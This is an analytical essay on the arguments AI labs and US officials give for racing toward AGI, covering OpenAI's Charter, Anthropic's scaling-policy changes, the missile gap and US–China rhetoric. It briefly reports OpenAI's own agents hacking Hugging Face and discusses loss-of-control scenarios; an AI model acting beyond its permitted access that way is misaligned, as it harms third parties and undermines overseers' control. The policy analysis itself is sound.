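In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

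Here OpenAI accepted that the better-hands argument would stop supporting its own work if another safe project were close to building AGI, because OpenAI would no longer need to build it first. But the condition is hard to meet. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project shared its values, and people who start a laboratory because they distrust the existing ones are unlikely to decide that a rival does. The promise also doesn't apply if the leading rival is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous, and it doesn't cover the possibility that nobody knows how to build AGI safely.

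The Charter also contains the influence argument. OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge to deal effectively with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It offered no evidence for this and no way to tell if it was wrong. One test would be whether outsiders, such as academics or campaign groups, managed to get rules passed without building AI themselves.

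*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five principles for OpenAI, and the promise to step aside for a safer rival was not among them. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be too strong, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign over the company's restructuring, has a table in which the promise disappears by default under one arrangement and survives with the rest of the Charter under another. OpenAI has neither publicly withdrawn the promise nor said that it would still honour it, although Altman wrote in April that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change.

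He said instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is vaguer than the Charter, with no trigger and no commitment to give up the lead. But it goes further in one respect, because it allows for a time when no laboratory is ready to continue.

Altman now treats concentration as the main danger, which may explain the change, although he did not give this as a reason. The Charter's promise would concentrate the work in one trusted project. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this should be reluctant to help one rival finish, however careful the rival is. If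 this explains the change, OpenAI's case for building has shifted from making AGI safely to distributing it widely, and evidence that another laboratory was more careful would no longer weaken that case.

### Accepting some harm

Altman made the benefit argument in an October 2026 interview with Politico. "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening", he said, in return for the benefits of the technology and the freedom to use it. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) reports that he would not trade those benefits for a guarantee against major hacks, scams and misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. He added that some harm comes with the lighter regulation that OpenAI prefers, while society works out how to be resilient.

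He limited this argument to harms from which society can recover and learn. Most people already reason this way about cars. He does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI. Some of the outrage missed that he was not claiming cures and growth could compensate for a chance of human extinction.

The two kinds of harm may be hard to separate. TechSpot mentions that OpenAI's own agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is both a hack, which Altman would tolerate for the sake of progress, and a small loss of control, which he would not. If ordinary incidents are early signs of catastrophic ones, tolerating them while building stronger systems could be a mistake even by his own standard. He named no measure or level of harm that would lead OpenAI to change course.

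In the interview, Altman also distinguished OpenAI from people who think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules Anthropic proposes would apply only to the most advanced models. The reply addresses a complaint about overregulation, but not how much power the few companies able to build those models would have.

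### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. This is the better-hands argument applied to a former employer. He gave this account years later, while running a competitor, so it is weak evidence about what happened inside OpenAI.

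The fullest early statement of the company's reasons is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A major reason for the company to exist, it explains, is that safety research has to use frontier systems. This is the access argument, and Anthropic gave four grounds for it:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles.
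- Researchers need to learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to found a company that trains and sells them. Anthropic partly answered this by saying that an organisation that can quickly put the latest safety research into real systems is also important. In 2023 it could fairly have added that no law gave outsiders access to frontier models.

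The argument would be wrong if research on smaller models were enough. Anthropic considered this and wrote that "we don't believe that's the situation we're in", but did not describe what evidence would change its mind. It was more open about the downside of its approach, saying that it must try hard to avoid safety research that speeds up dangerous technology, without being so cautious that careful researchers only ever study systems far behind the frontier.

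Anthropic faced this trade-off with the first Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began releasing Claude later, once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. The delay was a sacrifice that a company indifferent to racing would be unlikely to make. But it ended because of other companies' progress. Once rivals had released something nearly as good, holding Claude back protected less, so the replacement argument that Anthropic had resisted in 2022 soon applied to the company.

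Anthropic also named a condition under which AI development should stop. It described three scenarios for how hard it might be to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and in the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, controlling a system much more capable than its makers is essentially impossible, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to gather the evidence and warn others. In a near-pessimistic scenario, it might push for a halt while research caught up.

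Anthropic has described a pessimistic scenario in which its main product should not exist, which few companies have done. To its credit, it also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems arrive, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. This makes it hard to know when to stop, because a company that keeps building until it has evidence of the pessimistic scenario may get that evidence too late. Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not say how acting that way would differ from simply being careful.

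Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, was unconvinced for another reason. In *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes, he objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or staff, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He thought any claim that Anthropic would resist this pressure needed an extended defence. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. The policy that Anthropic published six months later provides some evidence on this second point.

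### What Anthropic would do if rivals did not pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. In a footnote, the company rejected the replacement argument, writing that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat dangerous models elsewhere as making its own acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling recklessly and AI could help to stop it.

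In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception in another footnote. If a different developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its extra contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge publicly how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act. The main text of the May 2025 version still had a firm rule: if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards were adequate, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling".

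Anthropic revised several other promises when the time came to keep them. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before training models at the third. It dropped this rule in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, the month it first activated third-level safeguards, it narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasonable technical reasons for each change, but the changes also show how much freedom a company has when it writes and amends its own rules.

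The largest change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) came in February 2026 with version 3, and the company now treats the risk as a collective problem. In the version in force since July, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer while others moved ahead "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

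The two remaining commitments to delay both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
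| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| Several developers are level, and at least one is careless or its safety is unknown | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes what most people mean by a race, and the commitments do not cover it. The second row resembles a conditional pause, but a weak one, because it requires Anthropic to match the others' safety and does not require anyone to stop.

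Anthropic's reasoning would be wrong if a lone pause led governments or rivals to act, if the paused company could do most of its safety research on the models it already had, or if rivals did not speed up without a careful competitor. None of these possibilities has been tested. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its earlier promise because of that forecast, before any rival had forced it to.

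When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it assessed how the earlier policy had worked, and that assessment bears directly on the influence argument. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union later required frontier developers to publish such frameworks. The third-level safeguards had proved affordable. These are successes, although an observer can't tell how many would have happened without Anthropic.

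Danger thresholds had mostly failed to produce the hoped-for agreement. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models came out before the trials ended. Governments moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, "currently not possible".

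This admission is unusually frank, and it complicates the influence argument. The company joined the race partly to persuade others to be careful. It got them to publish policies but not to agree on when to stop, and it then cited that lack of agreement as a reason to withdraw its own promise to stop.

Outside reactions were mixed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but notes that it lowered no safeguard already in place and added regular public reports on overall risk. Its writers' initial reaction was nonetheless "rather negative". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety promises as worthless. Anthropic answers that it always described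 the policy as a living document, and that it chose to admit the problem openly rather than define the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy.

### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei had made the replacement argument in its broadest form a month before the policy changed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because the recipe for building it was too simple. If one company held back, he argued, others would build it almost as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would continue. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, if democracies kept advanced chips from their rivals. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes the essay's line "Humanity needs to wake up".

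Amodei argued in January that an industry slowdown was untenable. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down, or a treaty that held, would show that this argument was wrong, but he did not say then that he was seeking either. Eight months later, he publicly asked the industry to slow its pace, and Altman backed the request the same day. The January argument may still have been sincere, since the danger had grown and governments had become more interested by September. But a slowdown may have been more feasible all along than it sounded in January.

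In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out what governments should do. He explained that Anthropic had until then asked for milder measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because stricter safety rules written before the risks were clear could easily have missed the real dangers. Now, he wrote, the risks had arrived. He asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block their release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

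This is the most concrete form of the influence argument, and it can be checked against Anthropic's conduct. The argument gains support if Anthropic uses its money and reputation to promote rules that would bind Anthropic itself, and it fails if the company lobbies to weaken such rules once they threaten its products, as the Center for AI Safety alleges it has done with some bills.

Amodei also said that more aggressive measures might become necessary if, "perhaps relatively soon", the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon. He did not describe the measures or say how anyone would know that the time had come, and he advised against getting ahead of the evidence. As with the pessimistic scenario of 2023, Anthropic says that a threshold exists without specifying it.

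Amodei wrote that AI would soon be so capable that he worried it could not safely "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he didn't exempt his own company. He proposed checks and balances, including structures like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. His worry is in tension with the better-hands argument, because if no company can be fully trusted with AI, the case for Anthropic depends more on how well others can check it than on how careful its founders are.

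### Musk and Hassabis

Musk warned in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI, that with AI "we are summoning the demon." In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and that July he launched xAI. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a superintelligence because they agreed AI could wipe out humanity.

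At xAI's launch, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He proposed making an AI that was "maximally curious", which would protect humanity because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without. This gives the better-hands argument some technical content, because it offers a reason why xAI's system would be safe where other approaches might fail. But a curious AI might also want to experiment on the things it finds interesting. Musk did not propose a way to test whether training for curiosity makes models treat people better, or say what result would make him stop. By 2025 he had fallen back on the argument that AI was coming with or without him, which does not depend on a theory of safety.

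Hassabis has said repeatedly that he would have preferred a slower path. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and had scientists use it on problems such as disease. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he indicated that he would support a pause if every other company and country did too. Semafor reports that he and Amodei both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation.

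His condition is clear, but a single holdout anywhere would defeat it. In 2015 Altman justified founding OpenAI by pointing to Google. A decade later the head of Google's laboratory pointed to competitors, including OpenAI, to explain why Google could not slow down. Each may be describing his own position accurately, and in this way a race can continue even when everyone in it would prefer a slower one.

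### One person's reasons for joining

An employee's decision to join an AI company is different from a founder's decision to start one, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the more careful accounts of the former. His November 2025 essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes his move from a large grantmaker to a job helping to design Claude's character. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, or that private companies should be imposing risks of that size.

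Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite these beliefs because he thought that the character of these systems could matter a great deal and that he could help with it. Since the company would exist without him, he had to show only that his own work there would do more good than harm, not that founding the company was right. This is a more modest version of the access argument than the company's, because one philosopher adds little to the speed of the race.

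Carlsmith's decision to join the company could still be wrong. The work on character might make no difference to whether a very capable system is safe. Having a respected critic on the staff might make the company look more responsible than it is, or attract others whose work does speed up its AI development. Carlsmith took seriously the risk that the job would affect his judgement and his freedom to speak. Outsiders can check some of this over the years, such as whether he keeps publishing the same estimates, but it is much harder to check whether he would have been more critical had he not joined.

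### Money, status and self-deception

Critics often explain these decisions without referring to the stated reasons. After Altman's October interview, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, paraphrased him as saying "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* argues in more detail that Altman's April principles contrast power held by a few companies with power held by the people who use AI, and leave out the possibility of a market with many competing providers. This framing lets OpenAI present itself as a force for decentralisation while remaining a central supplier.

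Altman had anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looked "weird" but followed from a belief in universal prosperity, and that OpenAI deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny". Amodei has rejected the related charges that warnings are marketing and that the industry just needs better marketing. In the June essay he wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them.

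Ambition is a simpler explanation, and Altman hardly denies it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer said he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" in OpenAI's history and asked about Altman's personal motive. Altman answered that few things a person could do would be as exciting or useful as building AGI and making it a force for good. Rotblat heard something similar at Los Alamos, where the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Altman himself compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project in a podcast quoted by Platformer, and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?"

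Self-deception is harder to establish, but the builders take the possibility seriously. Altman's "ring of power" remark is a theory of how AGI distorts people's judgement, presumably including his own. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work had "perhaps" biased its prediction of rapid progress. Readers of the OpenAI emails disagree about how carefully the founders reasoned. One concluded that even at the highest level everyone was "flying by the seat of their pants". Another replied that Altman and Musk had both met the philosopher Nick Bostrom and read *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and that the founders had held long discussions from early on.

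Whether these motives matter depends on the argument. The claim that rivals would build the same thing just as soon is true or false regardless of what the speaker wants. The better-hands argument is more vulnerable to doubts about motive, because it assumes that the builder will stay careful even when that puts it at a disadvantage. Evidence that the builder is motivated by money or status counts against that assumption. So Matuschak's question about incentives was a fair objection to Anthropic's reasoning, and not merely an attack on its motives.

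Public documents cannot show what any of these people privately believe. Even the emails were selected by lawyers and by OpenAI during a dispute. In his May 2015 email, Altman was asking for help from Musk, a rich man who was known to fear AI and distrust Google. Altman may have meant every word, or he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

The timing of Musk's and Altman's early warnings is some evidence that they were sincere. Musk called AI a demon in 2014, and Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither had an AI company to promote at the time, so the theory that they invented the danger to sell a product doesn't fit. But their belief in the danger may not be why they decided to build, since someone can sincerely fear a technology and still strongly want to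 be the person who builds it. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is better evidence of belief than any essay, because it meant giving up a chance to be first, though the public record does not show how much the company thought it was giving up.

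## Speeches and policies that say a rival country must be beaten

The rival-state argument depends on what another country is building or planning. This is usually secret, so the public has to take the claim on trust. Historians can check it once the records open, often decades later, though American officials learned the truth about Soviet missiles within four years.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Two months later a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have 500 of these missiles by the early 1960s. In early 1960 the agencies still expected the Soviets to have between 140 and 200 by the middle of 1961, many more than the United States would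 have. Politicians called the difference the "missile gap".

The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, photographs from new spy satellites had brought the official estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25. There were actually four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, the only operational base. The United States had about forty missiles.

The analysts had known little about what the Soviets were building, so they estimated what Soviet factories could build if they tried. American spy planes found no missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the country, and believers in the gap assumed the bases were hidden. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But his first missile was huge and took many hours to prepare for launch, and he had decided to wait for a better one.

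Several groups and politicians gained from the false belief in a missile gap. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, made the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got some of his figures from an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. Khrushchev also gained for a while, because he got the prestige of a large missile force without paying for one. The Americans who warned of a gap may have believed in it. President Eisenhower doubted it, but his best evidence came from secret flights over Soviet territory that he did not want to reveal.

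Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled working long hours to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, and declining to join RAND's retirement plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In the summer of 1961 he heard that the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers believed the Soviets had 1,000 missiles. Weeks later Ellsberg learned that they had four. The Soviets could not have carried out the attack that he and his colleagues had spent years trying to deter. By his account the news changed little at RAND, much as the end of the German bomb programme had changed little at Los Alamos.

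The discovery that the Soviets were behind in missiles did not reverse the American build-up. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the Soviet inferiority that American officials had by then announced, and the Soviets later built more than a thousand long-range missiles of their own. A real race therefore followed the imaginary one, but it is harder to say that the false belief caused it, because the Soviets had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba.

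### American officials on AI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts and priority access to materials for AI and data-centre companies. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model, since it had no German rival for most of the war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the proposal as an expression of a belief that has taken hold in the United States that the two countries are already racing.

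The Trump administration began its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compared to the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that the space race ended when someone put a flag on the Moon, while AI competition has no such end. They also quote Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who ordered the military to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth thus acknowledged that military AI might not do what its makers want. Whether he was right to put speed first depends on the size of both risks, which the remark that "speed wins" does not help to estimate.

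Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026, in a week when AI researchers were publicly asking for a slower pace. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". He was claiming that China would continue whatever the United States did, and that falling behind is worse than anything else that could go wrong. The second claim rules out weighing China's progress against the chance of losing control of AI.

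Talk like this can change how people perceive risk without denying that AI is dangerous, because it gives them a different danger to worry about. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the technology's "biggest risk" was China surpassing the United States, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen said much the same in an essay against AI safety regulation. Someone persuaded by them may still rate the risk from AI as very high, but will want to reduce it by developing the technology faster.

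US officials have changed what they mean by winning the AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration feared that China might reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance, so it tried to cut off China's supply of advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers do not think AGI is close. For David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad, including some to China. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that even the United States has not consistently acted as though it were racing. If the race can justify both withholding chips and selling them, the claim that America must win gives very little guidance on policy.

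As with the missile gap, some of the people who warned about the rival stood to gain. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million military contract in 2022. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer repeats, Sam Altman warned intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. These interests justify checking the claims, but do not show that they are false. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has a financial interest on the other side and calls export controls "misguided".

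### What China is pursuing

China's documents give a good deal of support to people who doubt that there is a race to AGI. According to Transformer, the country's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race.

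The Chinese government's actions seem to fit these documents. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a national AGI project of the American kind would probably need. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who has written much of the criticism of the race story, wrote an article for The Wire China titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

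Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. They have much less money for it than American companies do. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. But China's caution may be partly due to a shortage of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that betting everything on scale makes little sense for laboratories with fewer of them. China might therefore become less cautious if it got more chips.

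Chinese accounts of relations with the United States describe both competition and a wish to limit it. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, describes strategic competition in advanced technologies as intensifying. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in November President Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries should guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua is a state news agency, so this is evidence of the position Beijing wants to be known for.

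All of this evidence is public, so it could miss a secret programme, just as published plans would have missed the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues write only that China is not obviously behaving "at any rate in public" as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. The critics are also less independent of one another than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same point. Still, nobody has published evidence of a secret Chinese AGI programme, and the missile gap shows the danger of treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

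### The case that the rivalry is real

China can be a serious rival without racing to AGI. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese models released early in 2026 scored within a few percent of the best American ones on tests, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were Chinese. Some of this progress came from copying. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic found three Chinese companies training their models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).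 The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between the two countries and the other between companies.

Falling behind could be dangerous even if Beijing has no grand plan. A Chinese company might build a very powerful system for commercial reasons, and the state could then take it over. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. Others think countermeasures would prevent this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence could keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call this fear reasonable.

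The most serious worry is that if AI systems can improve their successors, the first country to build such systems might gain a permanent lead, even over a rival only months behind. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson doubted this, arguing that progress usually brings diminishing returns and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let others catch up. They may be right about shortages, but AI now does more of the research. By September OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern".

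Aschenbrenner also argued that staying ahead helps with safety. A country with a healthy lead can use part of it to slow down and work on safety at the most dangerous moment, while a country that is level with a careless rival may feel unable to stop. This is probably the best reason for a worried person to support the race, but it holds only if the leader uses the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. Of the three risks their paper discusses (losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether), winning protects a country only from the first.

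The speed at which AI knowledge spreads can be used to argue for or against a pause. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Someone who agrees with Bessent can conclude that pausing for a few months would give away the American lead. But DeepSeek was following a path that o1 had shown would work, and companies that copy Claude's answers depend on an American model. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow down too, though they would not stop. Bessent ignores this dependence when he claims that the Chinese won't pause.

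Underestimating a rival is also risky, because its programme can be real even when the evidence for it is poor, as with the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Overestimating Soviet missiles wasted much money and added to the danger, but underestimating them might have left the United States exposed. This risk is a good reason to watch a rival closely and to protect one's own models from theft. It is a weaker reason to remove safety rules, since removing them may not slow the rival.

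### What race language does

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, from the danger of talking as if there were one. They argued that such talk could by itself create fear between countries, make open discussion harder and help to start a race. The paper was conceptual and included no data on how anyone had responded to race language.

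In theory, when one government announces that it is racing for dominance, officials in the rival country hear a plan to dominate them and respond by spending more, keeping more secrets or refusing to cooperate. The first government then points to this response as proof that it was right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own defence look like threats to the other. The theory also holds that, at home, such talk makes any delay seem to help the enemy, so people who ask for caution seem to want surrender.

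In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the theory to the United States and China. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues), and warned that believing it could make it come true. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

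There is little direct evidence of how this rhetoric affects people in the rival country. The best example comes from the researcher Samm Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The theory predicts this, but it is one person's remark. The effect of the rhetoric is also hard to separate from the effect of the Biden administration's restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which began in late 2022, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. Those restrictions would have given Chinese officials a reason to try to catch up even if nobody in Washington had used the word "race".

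The critics also have to explain why China still does not seem to be racing, even though American politicians and executives have talked about an AI race with it since 2017. The Five-Year Plan, with its cautious line on AGI, came out eight months after the Action Plan. The effect of such talk may be slow, or a shortage of chips may be hiding it. But evidence that China has not joined the race weakens the case that talk alone can draw it in.

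*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this belief is true only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and moving faster without rules makes the country safer overall. He disputes the first condition by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Test scores are a crude measure of a lead, but if it really disappears that fast, giving up lasting safeguards for it is a poor trade. He disputes the second by arguing that environmental rules helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. This is less convincing, since rules for cars may be a poor guide to rules for AI.

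Companies and their allies have used this argument. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. In 2024 a campaign funded by Andreessen's investment firm claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives treated his caution as close to disloyalty, accusing him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

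It is less clear whether the argument changes what governments do. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but the reasons he gave mostly concerned how it chose which models to cover. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States needed it to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a bill. California passed a different AI safety law that autumn. Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's safety order, but Trump cancelled it on the day R1 came out, and his party had promised to do so months earlier. Sacks was using the race to justify a decision already made. A government that dislikes regulation would probably find reasons to avoid it without China, though a foreign threat may make those reasons more persuasive.

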